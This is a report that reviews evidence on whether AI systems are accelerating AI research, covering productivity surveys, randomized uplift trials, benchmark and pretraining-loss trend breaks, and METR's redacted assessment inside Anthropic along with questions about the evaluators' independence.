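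METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking this is because its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, but they may have corrected too much, or their work may suit AI less well.

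### Polls inside the labs

Anthropic's own staff have given much higher figures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that the median Anthropic researcher said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. In a March poll about the newer Mythos, the geometric mean of the answers was about 4x.

Todd calculates that this increase amounts to about 16-fold growth a year, but part of it may have come from a change in who answered. According to METR, fewer than 20 people answered the survey about Opus 4.6, while 130 answered the Slack poll about Mythos.

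Greenblatt put the true uplift at about 1.6 instead of 4, and Todd says the AI Futures team's forecasters had a similar estimate. Todd has a separate reason for doubting large gains in early 2026. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only one hour at 80 percent, and researchers' real work is messier than the test tasks. Todd infers that the model could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which by Amdahl's law would keep the uplift below 2 however fast the model was.

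A researcher who correctly reports a fourfold gain on some tasks could also be wrong to assume the same gain across the whole job. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people about tasks that suit AI well. Among Anthropic's staff, 59 percent said that such a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. If AI makes half of a researcher's work four times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the overall uplift is 1.6, the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

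Questions about hours saved seem to produce lower estimates. Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If that lets them do 40 hours' work in 33, they are about 1.2 times as productive. Most of these scientists work outside AI labs and probably use agents less, which could also explain the lower figure.

OpenAI has described its staff's views more cautiously. In its September report, it gave no multiplier but said many employees had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It also warned that the overall pace of research would probably rise less than the counts of code and experiments. Its November report groups a section on researchers' perspectives on AI use with evidence about how research is done rather than about results.

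Voluntary polls also attract the people who use AI most. Suppose a lab has 30 heavy users with an uplift of 4 and 70 light users with an uplift of 1.5. If 60 percent of the heavy users but only 20 percent of the light users answer a poll, it gets 18 answers from heavy users and 14 from light ones. The median answer is 4, although the median researcher's uplift is 1.5. METR's survey had a similar weakness, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

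A lab can avoid relying on employees' memory by tracking what each of them produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't explain the increase. But employees may have adopted the tools just when they had a lot of suitable work. Output was also measured by things like code written and contracts processed, which may not reflect the value of the work.

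Wilmers and colleagues also found a limit on the gains, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and a poll about speed could easily leave out the time this takes.

### Giving or taking away access

In another kind of experiment, experimenters randomly choose which people get an AI tool and let them use it as they like. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that started in March 2026. The company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not adopted coding agents before, and compared them with a control group over six months.

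The researchers with free access started 14 percent more data-based projects, but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. The groups also differed only modestly in how much they used AI. For example, 34 percent of those with free access used it to clean data, compared with 25 percent of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of being offered an agent, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one all day.

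Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't, but researchers who adopt new tools early may have been more productive to begin with. The randomized part of the study found no increase in the number of papers within six months.

In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Developers using it went back to an older model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared how much work they got merged, meaning accepted into a project's main code, before and during the interruption. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), the rate hardly changed. Starting to use an agent at all made much more difference than having the best one.

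Merged changes are a crude measure, because a developer with a better model might make larger or better changes without making more of them. Slow code review can also hold the number down. The result is evidence against assuming that a better model immediately raises output, but researchers in a lab could still gain from one.

### An older model against a newer one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) uses a design that avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. Bravansky and Mahamud gave every participant the same task and randomly assigned each to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't withhold the tasks where it helps most.

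Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

The figure measures the gain from one model to another, so it can't be compared directly with the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll, which was relative to having no AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled researchers' output, as Anthropic's staff said, Fable 5 would raise it 3.6-fold on work like this. If Opus 4.6 raised output only 1.3-fold, Fable 5 would raise it 2.3-fold.

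Work like this, with a clear score and quick feedback, is also unusually favorable to AI. And because the test uses a single task, its confidence interval can reflect how much participants differ from each other, but not how much the speedup would vary between tasks. The true average speedup over a lab's work could easily lie outside that interval.

As in TasteVal, a slightly better result can look like a large time saving. METR counted only active human time, so the figure leaves out the hours spent waiting for agents and the cost of running them.

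These are reasons to repeat the experiment with more and different tasks. The design is sound, and unlike a trial that forbids AI, it will still work when nobody is willing to do research without AI.

### A usable number and its cost

To tell whether AI is speeding up its own development, a regulator mainly needs to know how uplift changes from one model generation to the next. Fixed-task experiments can measure this if a lab runs one on its own researchers for each major model. They are the only method described here that randomly assigns people to groups and compares them on the same work without requiring some of them to give up AI.

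*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a set of about 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI. It estimates that testing a new model this way would cost roughly $10,000 with ordinary software engineers, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. Different engineers would have to do the tasks each time, because people are faster at tasks they have seen before.

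Having more participants makes the result more precise. The next table is based on the assumptions that researchers using the same model typically differ in speed by a factor of about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale), that each works for eight hours, and that the measured speedup is 1.8. The cost is calculated at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial.

| Participants, half on each model | 95% confidence interval | Cost of their time |
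|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 to 3.3 | $12,000 |
| 40 | 1.3 to 2.5 | $48,000 |
| 160 | 1.5 to 2.1 | $192,000 |

A regulator could hardly tell a large improvement from none with ten participants. Forty would be enough to detect a large improvement, and 160 would be better spread across several tasks than all given the same task.

Researchers at leading labs cost far more than $150 an hour. If they cost $1,000 an hour, 160 of them would cost about $1.3 million for the day. Their use of AI would add about $400,000 at list prices, based on OpenAI's median of $2,400 per researcher per day. The total of about $1.7 million for each major model is a lot for a small research group but very little for a company that trains such models.

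The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of participants. The LessWrong post warns that labs train new models to do well on work that is easy to check, so a test made up of such tasks would exaggerate the gain. People's work also changes as AI takes over parts of it. An outside evaluator could reduce both problems by drawing tasks at random from a lab's recent projects and having experts grade the results without knowing which model each participant used. METR's assessment inside Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders the access this would need.

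Multiplying the speedups measured from one generation to the next also multiplies their errors. If each of three tests overstates the speedup by 20 percent, the combined figure is 73 percent too high. A regulator would need an occasional comparison with people who have no AI. METR suggests offering people money to give up AI tools, then taking the tools away for a month from some of those who accept. That would be expensive for workers who depend on the tools. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month, and an employer might lose more than that in unfinished work.

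Labs could run surveys between experiments. METR paid about 70 percent of its survey respondents a total of roughly $49,000, an average of $200 each. It recommends that labs ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more accurately than the researchers using the tools. If a lab also asked the participants in its experiments the survey questions, it could measure how much its own staff exaggerate and correct its later surveys.

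## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

Researchers can become much more productive without their lab's models improving any faster, for example if new ideas are getting harder to find. The most direct way to check whether progress is speeding up is to measure the models themselves. Several measures of their abilities have risen faster since 2024, and OpenAI's base models began to improve much faster in early 2026. The evidence that these changes happened is stronger than the evidence about what caused them.

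### Testing for a break in a trend

The usual method is to plot the best score so far against time and check whether a bent line fits the points better than a straight one. A bent line has more parameters, so it always fits past data at least as well. A fairer test is to compare how well the two lines predict results that weren't used to fit them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures. It tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later models' results, then added one more data point and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. It also varied which models it counted, because a company that releases small updates more often can seem to be progressing faster.

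The result also depends on the scale, because a benchmark score has no natural unit. In the next example, a company's models improve on the same test for five years.

| Year | Correct answers | Gain in percentage points | Correct answers for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | 0.11 |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | 3 |
| 5 | 90% | 15 | 9 |

Progress looks different on two scales, neither of which is the true one. Measured in percentage points, it speeds up and then slows down, but the ratio of correct to wrong answers triples every year, which looks like steady progress.

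Epoch AI's indexes use a scale of the second type, which lets it combine tests of very different difficulty. In its mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to match its broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A gain of ten points always multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor, but it needn't have the same practical importance everywhere on the scale.

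Time horizons have a natural unit, the time a task takes a person, but equal proportional increases in that time aren't equally hard for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models made the first jump in one year and the second in the next, a chart of doubling times would show a constant pace even though progress had accelerated.

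### The break in 2024

Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speedup in ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. On each measure, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

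| Measure | Estimated change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, reasoning models compared with others | From 6 to 14 points a year | 2.3 times |
| ECI, before and after April 2024 | Growth rate up 90% | 1.9 times |
| Time horizon, before and after October 2024 | Growth rate up 40% | 1.4 times |
| Time horizon, recent models compared with METR's original trend | Doubling time from about seven months to about four | 1.75 times |
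| WeirdML V2, a machine learning test | None found | |

The first three rows come from separate analyses by Epoch AI. In the fourth, time horizons now grow eightfold a year instead of about 3.3-fold. A 40 percent speedup would have shortened the doubling time from seven months to only five. The estimates differ because they compare different periods and groups of models, so "roughly one and a half to two times as fast" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

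The change in doubling time is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every model's time horizon raises the whole line without making it steeper. The reanalysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated recent growth.

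WeirdML V2 may be an exception because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't trained them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have improved as quickly. The speedup is therefore good evidence about the engineering half of AI research, but weak evidence about the judgment needed to direct it.

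Epoch AI also found that several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines did. The straight lines would mean that progress moved to a new, steady speed, while a hyperbola would mean that it was speeding up without limit. The data up to April 2026 aren't enough to tell which is right.

### One break or two?

The best ECI scores across all companies show no second break, but Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. The next table compares the first and last models in each period, using scores published by Epoch AI.

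| | Autumn 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model from any company | 14.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year |
| Anthropic's best model | 12.9 points a year | 21.4 points a year |

Anthropic's later figure could be wrong by four or five points a year, because each score is uncertain by two or three points. But the scale probably doesn't explain that figure. OpenAI's models covered nearly the same range, from 143 to 162, at about 14 points a year. If those points were unusually easy to gain, OpenAI's models should have sped up there too.

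In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist argues that each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024 and set the pace for the industry. Anthropic followed about a year later and caught up. If AI agents had caused a second doubling, the industry's best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

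METR's October assessment inside Anthropic included a graph of AECI, a version of the index that covers some of the company's unreleased models. The recent trend on that graph is 29 points a year. METR argued that a single jump could not explain the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted the graph and found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. The distinction matters because a jump brings the next few years' capabilities forward once, while a steeper slope keeps reducing the time regulators have. Only results from later models can show how much of the change was a jump.

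### The record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, testers look up the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results:

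loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, or about 2.15 here, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 2.15 means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better.

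On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes that labs use their models' loss to set shared safety limits. It reports the loss of 13 OpenAI base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later, METR published its analysis of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

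| Period | Fall in loss per year | Fall in perplexity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2% |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 14% |

Loss has fallen about seven times as fast since the break. By these fitted lines, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in all the years between GPT-3.5 and the break. The usual scaling laws instead predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if a lab adds computing power at a constant rate, because each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor than the last one did.

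METR's fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model that appears on the chart. Cotra and colleagues discuss what other data would help interpret the break. The ratio is less precise than it looks, because it comes from two straight lines fitted to 13 points and a few early results have a large effect on it.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects several concerns about the measurements. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which the post calls possible but unlikely.

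Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, calculated the perplexity of 19 open-weight models and found that the results differed little whether the test text was code, web pages or something else. This weakens Ord's objection, though OpenAI's mix of training data might have changed more than those models' did.

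The slow period before the break may be stranger than the break itself. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during the last two of those years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had found, and started using computing power it previously couldn't use well.

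If OpenAI had made the same total improvement at a steady pace since GPT-3.5, loss would have fallen by 0.04 to 0.05 a year. The rate since February is three to four times that. Delayed improvements could therefore explain much of the sevenfold ratio. How much they leave unexplained depends on whether the fast rate continues after the delayed improvements run out.

### When the measures disagree

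Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, when labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ordinary models gained about 6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals nearly four years of progress at the old pace, none of which showed up in the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, makes the same point about reinforcement learning.

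Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among the 19 open models, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year for models with equally good pretraining (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half the gain came from outside pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models.

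In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but ECI and MCI, an index used by Kinniment and colleagues, showed no matching speedup. METR suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the Swedish technology site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a capability test usually lets a model write at length before it answers. METR presented the explanation only as a hypothesis, in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

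ECI shows one acceleration, in 2024, while OpenAI's loss shows none until a very large one in 2026. Each is accurate about what it measures, but a regulator who based a threshold on only one of them could miss the change that matters.

### Chips, training methods, data or automated research

Steady growth in computing power can't explain a break in the trend, because it was already part of the earlier trend. Chips could be the cause only if a lab began buying them faster or using them differently. Labs do seem to have changed how they used chips in 2024, when they started to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason for longer. Epoch AI notes that these changes came so close together that their effects can't be separated in the data.

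Better training data can have a large effect too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with the same computing power, using different combinations of public methods and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. This ratio may not hold at a leading lab, because small models probably gain more from carefully chosen data than large ones do, and much research on model design was meant to make larger training runs possible rather than to save computing power on small ones.

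Automated research would work through these same causes, so it isn't really an alternative explanation. An agent might discover a better dataset, fix a fault that wastes chips or design new tasks for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements look like ones an automated researcher could find by simply testing the options. Finding that better data caused a break therefore wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had improved the data.

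Some breaks came too early for automation to be their main cause. In 2024, agents were too weak to do much research. By the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, its staff were producing only 2.5 times as much code as before. By Kwa's simple formula, that implies an uplift of about 1.6, which Greenblatt's rule converts into AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, but the company's ECI scores were rising about 1.7 times as fast. Agents may have contributed, but larger-scale reinforcement learning better explains most of the change.

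The same reasoning applies to the start of OpenAI's break. In February 2026, its median researcher used almost no agents, and the lab must have trained the models released that month even earlier. Automation is a more plausible cause of the improvement since then. By August, the median researcher was using about $600 worth of agents a day, and the loss was still falling quickly. Whether agents caused any of that fall is unknown.

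Even people with access to a lab's private data find this hard. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something that a lab could check.

| Cause | What a lab should find if this is the main cause |
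|---|---|
| More computing power | The speedup disappears when models trained with equal computing power are compared |
| More reinforcement learning | Base models improve at their old rate, and gains are largest on tasks a computer can grade |
| Better data | An old training method does much better with the new data |
| Automated research | Improvements found by agents account for most of the speedup |

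Comparing models at equal computing power would be the most useful start. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation instead of dates along the bottom. If the models since February were still on the old curve, OpenAI would only have used more chips, but if they were well below it, the company would have found better methods or data. A lab could also do what Patel and Han did, retraining small models with its methods from each quarter, to check whether efficiency grows faster as agents do more of the work.

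To credit AI with the improvements, a lab would also need to know who found them. An April 2026 METR study, described on its *Notes* page, sorted contributions to the public NanoGPT contest into those made by people and those made by agents. A lab could similarly log who proposed each change to its own training methods, who tested it and how much computing power it saved. Credit would sometimes be ambiguous, as when a person suggests an idea and an agent makes it work, but a steady rise in the savings from agents' own proposals would be strong evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

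Comparisons between labs are harder to interpret. If automation speeds up progress, labs that automated more of their research should have sped up more than less automated labs with similar growth in chips and staff. But there are only a few leading labs, they adopted reinforcement learning at different times, and a less automated lab can copy what its rivals discover. A better comparison would be between research teams inside one lab, with some teams given agents several months before others. The teams would have to work on separate problems, because otherwise they would share their discoveries.

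### The most direct signs come last

Regulators need to know how quickly AI systems are changing. Measures of the systems' abilities show this without assumptions about how code turns into research or research into better models. These measures also reflect the effect of every bottleneck, so they wouldn't change if agents produced ten times as much code but the systems got no better.

They respond late, however. Suppose agents double the pace of a lab's research in January. The resulting ideas go into a training run from April to July, and the lab releases the model in September. One good model could be a lucky jump, so analysts would want at least two or three more before calling it a new trend. By then, more than a year might have passed.

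Noise adds to the delay, because the ECI score of a new leading model is uncertain by about three points. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. A 25 percent speedup would take a year to produce the same gap. The tests can also saturate in the meantime, as METR's time-horizon tasks already have, and a saturated test can't show an acceleration.

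Epoch AI published its April 2026 analysis 19 months after the first reasoning models came out. METR identified the break in OpenAI's loss nine months after it began, and could do so only because OpenAI had just released the data. OpenAI could have seen the change much sooner, because a lab can measure a base model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning, safety testing or release.

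## Who can check what the labs report?

An AI lab usually learns about a speedup before anyone else and decides how much to make public. Almost all the evidence on code, experiments and productivity comes from companies that sell AI. These companies have reasons both to exaggerate the speedup and to play it down.

The reasons to exaggerate are mostly commercial. Anthropic sells coding agents, so its claim that engineers now produce eight times as much code also advertises its product. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company released this figure days after filing to go public and that nobody had audited it.

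A lab also has reasons not to report a large speedup, since doing so may attract regulators, help its rivals or trigger duties the lab has set itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

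METR also read the private version of that report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but the data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

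In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such filings, so a filing is somewhat better evidence than a blog post. But companies also use filings to warn of anything that might go wrong, so the phrase is only a rough guide to how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

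### A survey that couldn't support its conclusion

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

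METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Its own research had also shown how badly people answer questions like these. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

With fewer than 20 respondents, even a unanimous result would be weak evidence. Suppose 18 people answer and none thinks the model could replace a researcher. If 15 percent of the whole staff thought it could, a random sample of 18 would miss all of them about one time in 20. Miscounting one answer would change the result by about 6 percentage points.

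METR's other main objection was that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. A larger survey would not have fixed this, since every employee could correctly answer that the model can't replace them even while it makes their lab much faster.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The lack of such reports is reassuring only for public models, because outsiders can't use a model that a company keeps internal.

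METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answers, and also called for evidence that would give earlier warning. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's case also relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but ordinary readers had not.

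### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much closer access to the evidence later in the year. Its evaluators worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a combined workload of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

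This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR relied on documents and conversations with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could check whether Anthropic's records and its employees' accounts were consistent, but it could not rerun the tests on those models.

The records included the date each model became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. With them, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

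METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The next table compares this conclusion with the published estimates it is based on, which use Anthropic's capability index, AECI.

| Basis for the estimate | Speedup since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
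| AECI, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent changes harder to measure.

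All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the answer. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim. METR is uncertain how these test scores relate to abilities in the wider world.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

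One outside check is to calculate how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be. If progress is twice as fast and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast, which would require a researcher uplift of about 4.2 by Greenblatt's rule. The same calculation gives an uplift of 1.7 if progress is 1.3 times as fast and 9 if it is three times as fast. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents in the spring, before Anthropic's staff had its newest models. That is below 4.2 but well within the range of 1.7 to 9.

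Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, arrives at a higher figure of about 10. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to make researchers more and more productive just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which seems to fit. But this is weak support, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and people have overestimated their own productivity before.

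Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes the finding more credible, because the evaluators were probably not looking to confirm what they already believed.

### The near-term risk

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", early hints that this might soon change.

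METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that existed on July 15 and was published on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. A lab whose current models are fairly safe can still be about to build much more capable ones, so regulators should not treat the low risk in July as a forecast.

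### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

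METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The public can partly check the estimate that progress has doubled, because METR could publish the AECI results. It can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, since Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted them. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted too. Regulators most need to know whether AI is causing the speedup and whether the speedup will continue, and on both questions the public has to rely mainly on METR's word.

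Anthropic's explanation is believable, because a rival would benefit from knowing which methods made training more efficient. But details of those methods would also be the best evidence that AI had found them. As AI does more of the research, more of the evidence about automation will be a trade secret.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

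### How independent are the evaluators?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. By mid-October, six METR employees had equipment, workspace and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

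In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banks because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to follow the rules for accountants who audit companies.

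Another conflict of interest arose during the assessment. A member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment, but it can't do this kind of work unless Anthropic gives it access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

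It is hard to tell from the result whether this dependence influenced METR. The finding was less comfortable for Anthropic than its public wording in August, but it also supported Amodei, who had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A better test would be whether a second team reached the same conclusion from the same data. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

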